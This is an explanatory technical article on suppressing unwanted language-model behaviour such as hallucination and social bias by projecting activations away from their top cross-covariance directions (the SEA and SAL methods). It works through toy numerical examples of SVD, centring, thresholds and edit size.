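# Suppressing unwanted model behaviour by projecting activations onto the directions that co-vary least with it, with the smallest change

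## Activations, covariance and projection

Activation editing changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. Researchers have tried it on false answers, social bias and toxic text, among other things. One version records the activations during an unwanted behaviour, finds the directions that vary most closely with them, and removes those directions from the activations for new prompts. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) included this step in their method, SEA, in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*. An older method, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), instead removes directions that vary with a label.

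Editing activations at run time is appealing partly because it avoids further training. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that such training takes substantial computing resources and can damage fluency or performance on unrelated tasks. Run-time edits can still do the same kind of damage, and much of the mathematics of projection is about keeping that damage small.

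### How an activation becomes text

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. An activation is one of these vectors. In LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and Qiu and colleagues used for most of their tests, each activation has 4,096 entries. Geometrically, an activation is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space.

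Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical blocks. Inside a block, an attention module brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, then processes each token's vector separately. Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. Leaving out the normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the block as two additions:

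x′ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

The running total x is usually called the residual stream. SEA edits the MLP's output, MLP(x′), just before the block adds it to the stream. Removing a direction there removes it only from that MLP's contribution, so whatever the attention module and the earlier blocks have added in the same direction stays in the stream. Qiu and colleagues apply the edit at every token in each of the last several blocks.

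After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). Each score is the dot product of the final vector and that token's column (multiply their matching entries and add up the results). Removing a direction from the final vector therefore changes the score of every token whose column points partly along that direction. An edit in an earlier block also affects the scores indirectly. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel between components across layers and positions, so every later block computes on the altered vector, and so does the attention module when it processes later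 tokens.

Experiments confirm that changing a model's activations changes the text it writes. In *PERSONA* (2026), researchers added vectors for personality traits to a model's activations and had a second model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait. The ratings rose steadily with the vector's strength, and subtracting the vector suppressed the trait. However, traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, barely appeared even at high strengths. Barez and colleagues treat such results as evidence that a direction causally influences a behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the model produces it. They also warn that a direction found on one task or model may fail on another.

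### Good and bad answers in the same space

An edit can be selective only if activations differ between good and bad answers. Qiu and colleagues plotted activations of the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B for two sets of paired answers: factual and hallucinated ones from the HaluEval dataset, and unbiased and biased ones from BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. The good and bad answers formed partly separate clusters, more clearly for hallucination than for bias. The plots used t-SNE, a technique that reduces many dimensions to two while keeping neighbouring points together where possible. It does not preserve straight lines or distances, so the plots can at best suggest that a single direction separates the clusters. Work on personality traits gives firmer support for the general idea. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the position of the last prompt token's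 activation along a trait direction predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait.

If the residual stream is the only channel between blocks, the same 4,096 numbers must carry the grammar of the sentence, the facts it draws on and the state of any reasoning, as well as the tendency to hallucinate. A crude edit disturbs all of these. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) added a trait vector at one layer with strengths from −5 to 5 and found that the text lost coherence at the extremes. The method therefore uses covariance to identify the directions tied to the bad behaviour, and orthogonal projection to remove them while changing as little else as possible.

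### Variance, covariance and cross-covariance

A toy model whose activations have two entries is enough to show the steps. Suppose someone runs it on four prompts and records two activations for each, always at the last token. The neutral activation comes from the model's default state, and the negative activation comes from the prompt with an undesirable completion attached.

| Prompt | Neutral activation | Negative activation |
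|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (6, 0) |
| 2 | (−4, −3) | (−6, 0) |
| 3 | (−3, 4) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (3, −4) | (0, −2) |

Variance is the mean squared difference from the average, and it measures how widely a quantity spreads. The first neutral entry takes the values 4, −4, −3 and 3, with average 0, so its variance is (16 + 16 + 9 + 9)/4 = 12.5. The second entry has the same variance.

*Data Mining and Exploration* (Gutmann and Onken, 2021) describes covariance as a measure of the strength of the linear association between two quantities. To compute it, one multiplies the two quantities' differences from their own averages, then averages the products. A positive covariance means that the quantities tend to rise together, and a negative one means that the first tends to rise as the second falls. For the two entries of the neutral activations, the products are 12, 12, −12 and −12, so the covariance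 is 0. These activations spread equally in all directions, so they alone give no reason to prefer one direction over another.

A cross-covariance matrix shows how each entry of one vector varies with each entry of another. Here the rows correspond to entries of the neutral activations and the columns to entries of the negative activations. The covariance of the first neutral entry with the first negative entry is (4·6 + 4·6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 12, which goes in the top left. Calculating the other three the same way gives a matrix Ω with first row (12, −3) and second row (9, 4).

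Two properties of this matrix carry over to real models. First, covariance depends on scale. Doubling every value of the first neutral entry doubles the whole first row, although the association is no stronger than before. Correlation would correct for this by dividing by the spread of each quantity, but Qiu and colleagues use covariance, so entries with large values count for more. Second, their formula averages the raw products without subtracting any averages first, because it assumes that the activations have mean zero. If they don't, the result can differ from the covariance. Adding 10 to the first entry of every activation in the table, neutral and negative alike, leaves the covariance of those entries at 12 but raises the average of their raw products to 112.

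### Singular value decomposition

A singular value decomposition (SVD) of Ω gives directions that one could remove, whereas none of the four numbers in Ω belongs to a single direction. It writes Ω as UΣVᵀ, where the raised T means that rows and columns swap places. The columns of U are directions for the neutral activations, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The columns of V are the matching directions for the negative activations. Σ holds one non-negative number for each pair of directions, called its singular value, with the largest first.

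For the toy matrix Ω, the first pair is u₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₁ = (1, 0), with singular value 15. The second pair is u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0, 1), with singular value 5. Multiplying these back together recovers Ω, whose first column is 15u₁ = (12, 9) and whose second column is 5u₂ = (−3, 4).

The singular values are covariances. The four neutral activations have components 5, −5, 0 and 0 along u₁, and the four negative activations have components 6, −6, 0 and 0 along v₁. The covariance of these two lists is 15, the highest for any pair of unit directions, compared with 12 for the original first entries. The covariance along u₂ and v₂ is 5, so u₂ is the least-covarying direction of the toy model. An edit against the bad behaviour would keep u₂ and discard u₁, even though the neutral activations vary equally along both.

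The sum of the singular values also gives a rough measure of how strongly two sets of activations vary together. Qiu and colleagues computed a normalised version of this sum for every layer of six models on HaluEval. It was highest in the top layers of most models, which they connect with earlier findings that bottom layers capture basic linguistic features while top layers serve higher-level tasks. This is a reason to edit the top layers, where an edit should be less likely to damage basic grammar. Google's Gemma models had high values in the bottom layers as well, so this reasoning does not hold for every model.

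### Projecting a direction out

The orthogonal projection of a vector onto a line is the point where a perpendicular dropped from the vector's tip meets the line. For a vector z and a line along d, the textbook formula, given for instance in *Orthogonality and Projections*, is (z·d/‖d‖²)d, where z·d is the dot product and ‖d‖ is the length of d. If the line runs along a direction u of length one, the division drops out and the projection is u(uᵀz), with uᵀz another way to write the dot product. This is the part of z that lies along u. Subtracting it leaves

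z − u(uᵀz).

If z = (7, −1) and u = u₁ = (0.8, 0.6), the dot product uᵀz is 5.6 − 0.6 = 5, so the part of z along u is 5u = (4, 3). Subtracting this from z gives (3, −4), which has no component along u because 0.8·3 − 0.6·4 = 0. This holds for any z and any unit vector u, because uᵀ(z − u(uᵀz)) = uᵀz − (uᵀu)(uᵀz), which is 0 when uᵀu = 1. Since no component along u is left to subtract, applying the edit again changes nothing.

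The length of u matters. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula as x − r rᵀx, where r is a steering vector, but this is a projection only if r has length one. If r had length two, the formula would subtract four times the correct amount and reverse the activation's component along r.

In two dimensions, removing u₁ is the same as keeping only u₂, so the result (3, −4) is the projection of z onto the line through u₂. With thousands of dimensions, one usually keeps many directions. If these are the columns of a matrix Ū, the projection of z is ŪŪᵀz. By the Best Approximation Theorem (taught, for example, in a linear algebra course at Purdue University), this is the closest point to z among all combinations of the kept directions. In the example, the edit moves z by a distance of 5, whereas moving z to (0, 0), which is on the same line, would move it about 7.1. The edit size is the square of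 the distance moved, averaged over many activations.

Adding a fixed steering vector is a more common way to edit activations than projection. Barez and colleagues describe the standard recipe, which subtracts the average activation for the unpreferred behaviour from the average for the preferred one, then adds some multiple of the difference at run time. Addition shifts every input by the same amount, while projection removes an amount that depends on the input. Suppose the steering vector is (−4, −3), which is −5 times u₁. For z = (7, −1), both edits give (3, −4). An activation of (−3, 4) has no component along u₁, so projection leaves it unchanged, but addition moves it to (−7, 1), which has a component of −5. At (8, 6), where the component is 10, projection removes all of it and addition removes only half. Addition also has a strength to tune, and it can push the component past zero towards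 the opposite behaviour, which projection cannot do.

That last difference can be a disadvantage of projection. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, point out that a model which has lost the concept of toxicity may no longer be able to tell toxic text from harmless text, and might then produce more toxic text. The toy model shows how such a loss happens. Prompts 1 and 2 have neutral activations (4, 3) and (−4, −3), which differ only along u₁. Projecting out u₁ turns both into (0, 0), which also removes anything else that distinguished the two prompts in this layer.

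This problem is probably worse in real models, because they seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a space holds only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some features must overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up others. For example, if three features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, projecting out the first leaves each of the other two with about 87% of its length, but they now point in opposite directions and cancel when both are present at equal strength. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that some concepts do not lie along straight directions. Even without superposition, the projection in the earlier toy example lost the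 difference between two prompts, because removing any direction takes away some of everything else stored along it as well as some of the unwanted behaviour.

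## How the least-covarying directions are found and applied

How much information a projection destroys depends on which directions it removes. SEA ranks directions the same way as an older method, SAL, which Shao, Ziser and Cohen presented in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2023). SAL was designed to remove a "guarded" attribute, such as gender or race, from the vectors that represent words or texts, so that a classifier using those vectors cannot rely on it.

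SAL drops the directions with the largest singular values and keeps the rest, which is the reverse of how people normally use SVD, for instance to compress data or to find what two datasets share. The University of Edinburgh's *Erasure of Information from Neural Representations*, a short account of the project, describes this as "flipping singular value decomposition on its head". The "gold" in the paper's title refers to the weak directions that most users of SVD throw away.

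### SAL's procedure and results

SAL starts from n examples, each with a vector x and a label z. For gender, z could be a one-hot vector, which has one entry per class: (1, 0) for male and (0, 1) for female. The procedure has four steps:

1. Multiply every entry of x by every entry of z, which gives the matrix xzᵀ, and average these matrices over the examples. The result is the cross-covariance matrix Ω.
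2. Compute the SVD of Ω. The columns of U are directions for x, ranked by how strongly they co-vary with the label.
3. Choose a number k and drop the first k columns of U. This leaves a matrix Ū with columns k + 1 to d, where d is the number of entries in x.
4. Replace each x with its projection ŪŪᵀx.

To choose k, Shao and colleagues set a ratio α and take the smallest k for which the largest singular value of Ω is more than α times the largest one left after removing the top k. The value of k can be at most the rank of Ω, which is the number of its nonzero singular values, so the limit is two when the label has two entries.

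Their simplest test used GloVe, a public set of word vectors. They sorted the 150,000 most common words by position along the line between "he" and "she", then labelled the 7,500 words at one end male and the 7,500 at the other end female. A linear classifier, which separates classes with a flat boundary, predicted these labels perfectly from the original vectors. It still did after SAL removed one direction, but after SAL removed two, its accuracy fell to 50.2%, about the same as guessing. After the removal, the vectors' agreement with human ratings of word similarity stayed level or rose slightly in four comparisons, for instance from 0.37 to 0.39 on the SimLex-999 word list.

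Classifiers with curved boundaries could still predict gender after SAL had removed 30 directions. This is unsurprising because SAL can rank only two directions when the label has two entries. A variant called kSAL, which applies the same idea after transforming the vectors non-linearly, reduced the accuracy of two such classifiers to 44.5% and 50.2%.

A second test, closer to practical use, was to predict which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography. A classifier trained for this may recognise, say, male surgeons more often than female ones. With vectors from the text encoder BERT, removing two directions with SAL cut this gap from 0.21 to 0.09, while accuracy on professions fell from 0.80 to 0.78. An earlier method, iterative null-space projection, repeatedly projects the vectors until a linear classifier can no longer predict the attribute. It reduced the gap further, to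 0.06, but accuracy fell to 0.69. It also took 35 minutes to learn its projection, while SAL took about a third of a second.

These accuracies come from profession classifiers that Shao and colleagues retrained on the projected vectors. Classifiers trained on the original vectors often stopped working on the projected ones. To reduce this effect, they tried a weighted average of the projected and original vectors, and found that accuracy on both gender and profession fell as the weight on the projection rose. SEA may have the same problem, because it does not retrain the language model's later layers on the projected activations.

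### Replacing the label with an activation

SEA keeps SAL's algebra but replaces the label z with the negative activation h⁻, the activation at the end of a bad answer, so nobody has to decide how to encode "hallucination" or "bias" as a label. It also gives many more directions, because h⁻ has 4,096 entries in LLaMA-2-7B, while a gender label has two. In principle, SEA could therefore suppress a behaviour that involves dozens of directions.

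The replacement loses the contrast between two groups that SAL's label provides. The matrix for SEA's negative projection uses only bad answers, so it does not show how the activations would have differed had the answers been good. Qiu and colleagues computed a version with labels for their layer-by-layer analysis, which supports editing the top layers. They pooled activations from good and bad answers and measured their covariance with a good-or-bad label, much as SAL would. They used that matrix to study where to edit, but the projection does not depend on it.

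### Preparing the demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt with a completion, and SEA needs these in pairs that share a prompt. Qiu and colleagues used up to 2,000 pairs from HaluEval for truthfulness and 1,000 pairs from BBQ for bias. They illustrate the format with a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods:

| Part | Positive demonstration | Negative demonstration |
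|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Read questions literally, avoid common myths, and decline to comment unless certain | Identical |
| Worked examples | Six questions with answers, on subjects such as life expectancy, telescopes and the 1992 Olympics | Identical |
| Final question | Where did fortune cookies originate? | Identical |
| Final answer | The precise origin of fortune cookies is unclear | Fortune cookies originated in China |

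The BBQ pairs are built the same way. In one, two people are filling out tax forms, the text makes clear that one is undocumented, and the question is which person is a citizen. The final answers are just the two people's names.

SEA then runs every demonstration through the unedited model and saves each layer's MLP output at the last token. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the two members of a pair have the same activations until the final answer begins, and only the last token's activation depends on the whole answer. Qiu and colleagues compared token choices using the full version of SEA. With last-token activations, the model gave the best answer the highest probability on 39.41% of TruthfulQA questions. When they averaged over all tokens or picked one at random, the figure was 36.96%, the same as with no edit. They suspect that averaging lets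 the long prompt outweigh the short answer.

Their account of the neutral activation is less clear. They define it as coming from the prompt plus a completion that the model wrote itself, but when they describe the preparation, they take it from the prompt alone. If it comes from the prompt alone, it precedes any answer and belongs to a token that is usually part of the formatting shared by every prompt. The covariance would then be between activations before any answer and activations after a bad answer, not between activations after two finished answers.

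Other positions can suit other purposes. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) adapts SEA's neutral, positive and negative recordings to emphasise chosen parts of a prompt. It records the attention keys of individual tokens and edits them before the attention module computes its weights. A token's key is a vector that helps determine how much weight the module gives that token.

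### From recordings to a projection

Each prompt now has a neutral activation h and a negative activation h⁻ in every layer. For one layer, the cross-covariance matrix is

Ω⁻ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁻)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the n prompts. In LLaMA-2-7B it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million entries. From the SVD of Ω⁻, the edit uses only the columns of U⁻, the directions for the neutral activations, because the activations at run time are the model's ordinary ones too.

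SEA uses a threshold K, instead of SAL's ratio, to set the number of directions to remove, k. Each direction's share is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, and k is the smallest number of top directions whose shares add up to at least K. The negative projection removes those k directions and keeps the others.

Suppose a model has three-entry activations and Ω⁻ is a diagonal matrix with 3, 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal. The directions are then the three axes, and the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5. Their squares are 9, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 10.25, so their shares of the total are 87.8%, 9.8% and 2.4%. With K = 0.85, direction 1 alone is enough, so k = 1 and the activation z = (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2). With K = 0.9, direction 2 is also removed, which leaves (0, 0, 2). With K = 0.99, all three directions are removed, which leaves (0, 0, 0).

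In practice K is very high. The best values for LLaMA-2-7B were 99.8% for truthfulness and 99.9% for bias, so the kept directions account for only 0.2% or 0.1% of the total. They can still be the great majority of the 4,096 directions, because Qiu and colleagues found that the singular values fall off roughly exponentially. If each singular value were nine tenths of the one before, K = 95% would remove 15 directions, K = 99.8% would remove 30, and K = 99.99% would remove 44. Small changes in K near 100% can therefore considerably change how many directions are removed.

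Qiu and colleagues tried values of K from 95% to 99.99% and found that TruthfulQA scores rose as K increased to about 99.5%, then declined. K also sets the cutoff for the positive projection, so either half of the method could have caused the decline. *IDEEA* (2026) tuned both K and the number of layers to edit when it reran SEA for comparison with a newer method.

At run time, SEA multiplies the MLP output at every token by ŪŪᵀ, using a separate matrix for each of the last L layers. The full method then merges the result with the positive projection. L was 21 of the model's 32 layers for truthfulness and 3 for bias. Computing the projections for all 21 layers took about two and a half minutes on a GPU and only has to be done once.

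However, the activations at run time differ from the recorded ones in two ways. The recordings come only from last tokens, but the edit also changes the activations at all other tokens, including those in the prompt. The recordings also come from the unedited model, while at run time each of the 21 edited layers after the first receives input that earlier edits have altered, so its projection may no longer fit the activations it acts on.

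### Centring and the k-th direction

The formula for Ω⁻ gives true covariances only if the activations average zero. Qiu and colleagues don't make clear in the published description whether they first centre the activations by subtracting the average. In the instructions for their code, they go straight from saving the activations to decomposing them, without mentioning centring.

Skipping centring can change which direction is removed. In the earlier example with four prompts, the top direction was (0.8, 0.6) and accounted for 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. If 10 is added to the first entry of every activation and the activations are not centred, the top direction becomes about (0.997, 0.079) and its share rises to 99.9%. This is almost exactly the direction of the average activation, so projecting it out would mostly remove what all the activations have in common.

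SAL's result on GloVe may be an example of this. With centred vectors and two classes, Ω has only one singular value above zero, and its direction is the difference between the average male and average female vectors. Removing that direction should have left the linear classifier close to guessing. Instead, removing one direction had no effect on accuracy, and removing a second brought it down to chance. Uncentred vectors with one-hot labels would produce this pattern. Suppose the average male vector is (10, 1) and the average female vector is (10, −1), with equal numbers of each. The top direction is then (1, 0), which the two averages share, with a singular value of 7.1. Gender lies along (0, 1), which comes second with a singular value of 0.7.

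It is also unclear whether the edit removes the k-th direction itself. Qiu and colleagues write the kept columns as k to d, while SAL keeps k + 1 to d. Read literally, their formula would remove nothing in the three-dimensional example, where k = 1, because it would keep all three columns. SAL's convention fits their stated aim better, and the example above follows it. The instructions for the code do not settle this either, because the projection file names give the two thresholds (99.8% each) but not which columns the code keeps.

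If k is in the dozens, including or excluding the k-th direction makes little difference, because it is the weakest of the k. The choice matters much more if the activations are uncentred and their average dominates. In the shifted four-prompt example, one direction passes the 99.8% threshold by itself. The edit would then remove little besides the average under SAL's convention, and nothing at all under the literal reading.

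### How many directions a set of demonstrations can remove

The number of demonstrations also limits the edit. Each column of the matrix h(h⁻)ᵀ is a multiple of h, so each demonstration contributes only one direction to Ω⁻, and averaging over n demonstrations gives a matrix of rank at most n. With 25 demonstrations in a 4,096-dimensional model, at most 25 directions can have measured covariance with the negative activations, and the edit leaves at least 4,071 unchanged whatever the value of K. Centring lowers the limit from 25 to 24.

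Each removable direction is a linear combination of the recorded neutral activations. If a behaviour lies along a direction perpendicular to all of them, the edit cannot affect it, so the choice of prompts matters, especially when there are few.

Even so, Qiu and colleagues report that full SEA starts to improve both truthfulness and bias with only 25 demonstrations, so some of the useful directions must show up in a small sample. More demonstrations generally helped. One reason to expect this is the rank limit, which rises to 2,000 directions with 2,000 demonstrations. That is just under half the space, though the threshold will usually keep far fewer. Another is that chance correlations shrink as the sample grows. Two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of around 0.2, positive or negative, across 25 prompts, compared with about 0.02 across 2,000. SVD selects the directions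 with the strongest covariance, so it will tend to pick up these coincidences when the sample is small.

### Covariance that comes from the shared prompt

Adding more demonstrations does not fix the main weakness of the ranking. The neutral and negative activations in each product come from the same prompt, so they will vary together for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. In the fortune-cookie example, both follow a question about fortune cookies, and for the next prompt, both might follow a question about bees. Anything in the activations that reflects the question's subject, length or phrasing can vary together across the two sets of recordings.

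We can write the neutral activation as h = c + a and the negative one as h⁻ = c + b, where c is the part both get from the prompt. If a and b are unrelated to c and to each other, the covariance between h and h⁻ equals the covariance of c with itself. The top directions are then those along which prompts differ most, and the projection removes information about the prompt.

A small example shows how badly this could go. Let the first entry of an activation record the topic, 4 for geography and −4 for biology, and let the second record a tendency to hallucinate:

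| Prompt | Neutral activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|
| Geography 1 | (4, 1) | (4, 5) |
| Geography 2 | (4, −1) | (4, 5) |
| Biology 1 | (−4, 1) | (−4, 5) |
| Biology 2 | (−4, −1) | (−4, 5) |

Here Ω⁻ has 16 in the top left and zeros everywhere else. The projection erases the topic but leaves the tendency to hallucinate untouched, because every bad answer has the same high value of 5 in the hallucination entry, and a value that never changes cannot co-vary with anything. Subtracting the average neutral activation from the average negative one, much as people do to make a steering vector, would give (0, 5), which is the right direction.

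The ranking can pick out a behaviour only if the behaviour's strength varies from prompt to prompt, and varies in step in both sets of recordings. This is plausible for hallucination, because some questions are more likely to get a false answer than others, and the difference may well show in the neutral activation as well as after the bad answer. Suppose the last entry of the negative activations were 7 where the neutral entry is 1, and 3 where it is −1. The covariance along that direction would then be 2, but the topic direction, at 16, would still come first and hold 98.5% of the squared total. A threshold of 99.8% would remove both directions, and one of 95% would remove only the topic. SEA may need such high thresholds partly because the directions tied to the behaviour could rank well below stronger ones that reflect the prompt.

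Some evidence suggests that SEA's matrices contain more than the content good and bad answers share. If they held only shared content, the matrices for good and bad answers would be identical, and swapping them would change nothing. When Qiu and colleagues swapped them, the TruthfulQA score fell from 39.41 to 35.13, below the unedited model's 36.96. They take this as proof that the projections capture information about the behaviour. The drop shows that the two matrices differ in a way that matters for truthfulness, but it doesn't show how much of what the negative projection removes is bad behaviour and how much is ordinary content.

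Nobody seems to have measured that share for SEA, but recent work on steering vectors suggests that shared content can make steering much less effective. In a toy experiment, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) planted an irrelevant topic in the data used to build the vectors, which cut the effect of ordinary steering by 46%. The paper's proposed method lost only 12%, because it keeps directions along which the target concept varies and suppresses those that other classes share. SEA decomposes the matrices for good and bad answers separately and doesn't compare them when it ranks directions, so a direction that co-varies equally with both can still rank highest for removal.

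## In what sense the projection is the smallest edit

Because a projection also removes useful information, an edit needs some limit on how much it changes. Qiu and colleagues write that projecting with ŪŪᵀ removes the unwanted covariance "while minimising the editing", and they give the purpose as "to preserve model performance". By editing they mean the average distance between an activation and its edited version. They don't spell out why a short distance should preserve performance, but the argument seems to run like this:

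1. Training fitted the model's later layers to the activations that the model normally produces.
2. If those layers receive an input close to a normal one, their output should be close to the normal output.
3. So, among all the activations that count as acceptable, the one nearest to the original should do the least harm.

### Is a shorter edit a safer one?

Edited activations tend to differ from those the later layers normally receive. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt can produce. The proof covers addition, not projection. It relies on there being only countably many prompts but a continuum of possible activations. Almost every point in the space is therefore one that no prompt can produce, and even a tiny edit will land on such a point. This means that landing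 on one can't be harmful in itself, but it could matter how far the edit lands from the activations that prompts do produce.

The size of an edit can be measured in more than one way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common ways of editing activations and found that all three shifted them away from their natural distribution. One of their measures was the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. SEA's criterion measures how far each activation moves from its own starting point. If an edit swapped the activations of two prompts, SEA's criterion might show a large change, but the earth mover's distance would be zero because the cloud would stay the same. The later layers would still get familiar inputs, but the model would answer each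 prompt as if it were the other.

The claim that nearby inputs give nearby outputs has a precise form at the very end of the network. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, consider an edit e added to the final vector just before the unembedding matrix. They measure the change in the next-token probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If s is the largest singular value of the unembedding matrix, then

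KL ≤ ½ s²‖e‖².

Halving the length of the edit cuts this upper bound to a quarter. The bound doesn't apply directly to SEA, whose edits pass through further attention modules and MLPs that can shrink or amplify them.

The weak step in the argument is the conclusion that the nearest activation does the least harm. An upper limit on the harm from an edit of a given length shows that very short edits are safe, but not that the shorter of two edits is safer. Grant and colleagues point out that a change of any length is harmless to the model's output if it lies along directions that don't affect the later layers. They call other changes "pernicious" because these activate pathways that are dormant on normal inputs. Ranking edits by length would rank them by harm only if the later layers were about equally sensitive in every direction.

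The argument is still reasonable as a default, because staying close to the original activations is a sensible precaution when nobody knows which directions matter. Some such rule is also necessary. Singh and colleagues note that setting every activation to zero would also hide a concept from any classifier, but would remove all the other content too.

### The nearest point in the kept subspace

The mathematical part of SEA's claim is easy to prove. Let p = ŪŪᵀz be the projection of z, and let y be any other combination of the kept directions. The difference between z and y splits into two parts:

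z − y = (z − p) + (p − y).

The part z − p is perpendicular to every kept direction. To check this, multiply it by Ūᵀ. The columns of Ū have length one and are at right angles, so ŪᵀŪ is the identity matrix, and

Ūᵀ(z − ŪŪᵀz) = Ūᵀz − Ūᵀz = 0.

The part p − y is a combination of kept directions, so the two parts are at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖z − y‖² = ‖z − p‖² + ‖p − y‖².

The last term is zero only if y = p, so every other choice of y is further from z than p is.

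In the three-dimensional example, removing direction 1 turned z = (3, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 2), which is at a squared distance of 9 from z. Any other point with a zero in the first entry is further from z. For example, (0, 1, 0) is at a squared distance of 9 + 4 = 13.

The projection moves each activation to the nearest point in the kept subspace, so it also minimises the average distance and the average squared distance. However, the proof takes the kept subspace as given. SEA chose that subspace by covariance with the negative activations, without regard to the size of the edit.

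### What each removed direction costs

The edit size shows what that choice costs. The projection subtracts the component of z along each removed direction:

z − ŪŪᵀz = u₁(u₁ᵀz) + … + u_k(u_kᵀz).

These pieces are at right angles, so the squared length of the whole is (u₁ᵀz)² + … + (u_kᵀz)². If the neutral activations have mean zero, the average of (uᵀz)² is their variance along u, which equals uᵀΣu. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the neutral activations, and not the matrix of singular values that the same letter stood for in the SVD. Therefore

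edit size = u₁ᵀΣu₁ + … + u_kᵀΣu_k.

Removing a direction costs exactly as much as the neutral activations vary along it.

If the activations have a nonzero mean μ, removing a direction u adds (uᵀμ)² to the mean squared change in the activations. In the earlier example with four prompts, the neutral variance was 12.5 in every direction, so removing any one direction gave a mean squared change of 12.5. After the shift of 10 in the first entry, removing the uncentred method's top direction gives about 112, nearly nine times as much.

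A direction's variance and its singular value are different but related. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so a direction's squared singular value is at most its neutral variance times the variance of the negative activations along the matching direction. Removing a direction with a large singular value will therefore often change the neutral activations a lot. But a direction can also vary a great deal in the neutral activations while hardly co-varying with the negative ones, and removing it makes a large change that does little to suppress the unwanted behaviour.

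Suppose that in the three-dimensional example, where the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5, the neutral variances along the three directions are 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 8.

| Threshold K | Directions removed | Squared covariance removed | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 87.8% | 4 of 8 |
| 0.95 | 1 and 2 | 97.6% | 7 of 8 |
| 0.99 | 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 8 of 8 |

Raising K from 0.85 to 0.95 removes less than a tenth of the squared covariance but nearly doubles the edit size. Removing the first direction removes about 22 percentage points of squared covariance per unit of variance, the second about 3, and the third 2.4. So K sets the trade-off between removing covariance and keeping the edit small, and the last gains in removal can require the most editing per point. But if the neutral variance along direction 2 were 0.1, removing that direction would barely change the activations,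 and the same K would still select the same directions.

Ranking directions by covariance can also make the edit larger than necessary. Suppose two directions have singular values 3 and 2.9 and neutral variances 10 and 2. They account for 51.7% and 48.3% of the squared covariance, so with K = 0.45, removing either one would be enough. SEA removes the first, which removes a neutral variance of 10, although removing the second would remove only 2.

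For truthfulness, Qiu and colleagues chose K and their other settings by two-fold cross-validation on TruthfulQA, tuning on one half of the questions and testing on the other. The size of the edit could affect that choice only indirectly, if a large edit lowered the score.

The thresholds that they settled on could imply large edits. Take the extreme case of covariance that comes only from the shared prompt, with neutral and negative activations that differ by a constant. If the activations are centred, the singular values are then the neutral variances. If each is nine tenths of the one before, as in the earlier illustration, the edit sizes follow directly:

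| Threshold K | Directions removed | Share of neutral variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 79% |
| 99.8% | 30 | 96% |
| 99.99% | 44 | 99% |

The rate of decay in this example is made up, and real activations will be less extreme. The edit also does not change the rest of the residual stream. Still, the example shows that an edit can discard nearly all the variation in the layer's MLP output while keeping more than 99% of a model's 4,096 directions.

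### Three meanings of "minimal"

SEA's rule removes the fewest directions that any orthogonal projection could remove and still reach the threshold, because the top k singular directions hold at least as much squared covariance as any other k perpendicular directions.

Removing fewer dimensions has practical value. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, removed information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT's activations. Twenty rounds of iterative null-space projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while their method removed 17. They argue that when a model has lost hundreds of dimensions, it is hard to attribute a drop in its performance to the missing parts of speech. But counting dimensions treats all directions alike, whether the activations vary a lot along them or not at all.

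Qiu and colleagues mean that the projection moves activations the least average distance, which is true only among edits that land in the kept subspace. An oblique projection can remove the same covariance and land closer to the original, because it need not end up in that subspace. Belrose and colleagues also minimise average squared distance, but they describe it as a local approximation to other measures of change, such as KL divergence, which are harder to compute.

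The smallest edit can also mean the one that changes the model's output least, which is closer to what matters if the aim is to preserve performance. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe steering as finding the nearest activation that expresses a concept to a chosen degree, without specifying what "nearest" means. With ordinary distance, the answer is to add a multiple of the concept's direction. They object that "there is no reason that this should be the correct notion of distance" and use KL divergence instead.

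In one of their tests, Google's Gemma-3-4B had to continue a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", while the edit pushed it towards third-person verbs. Ordinary steering also moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to". The version based on KL divergence moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

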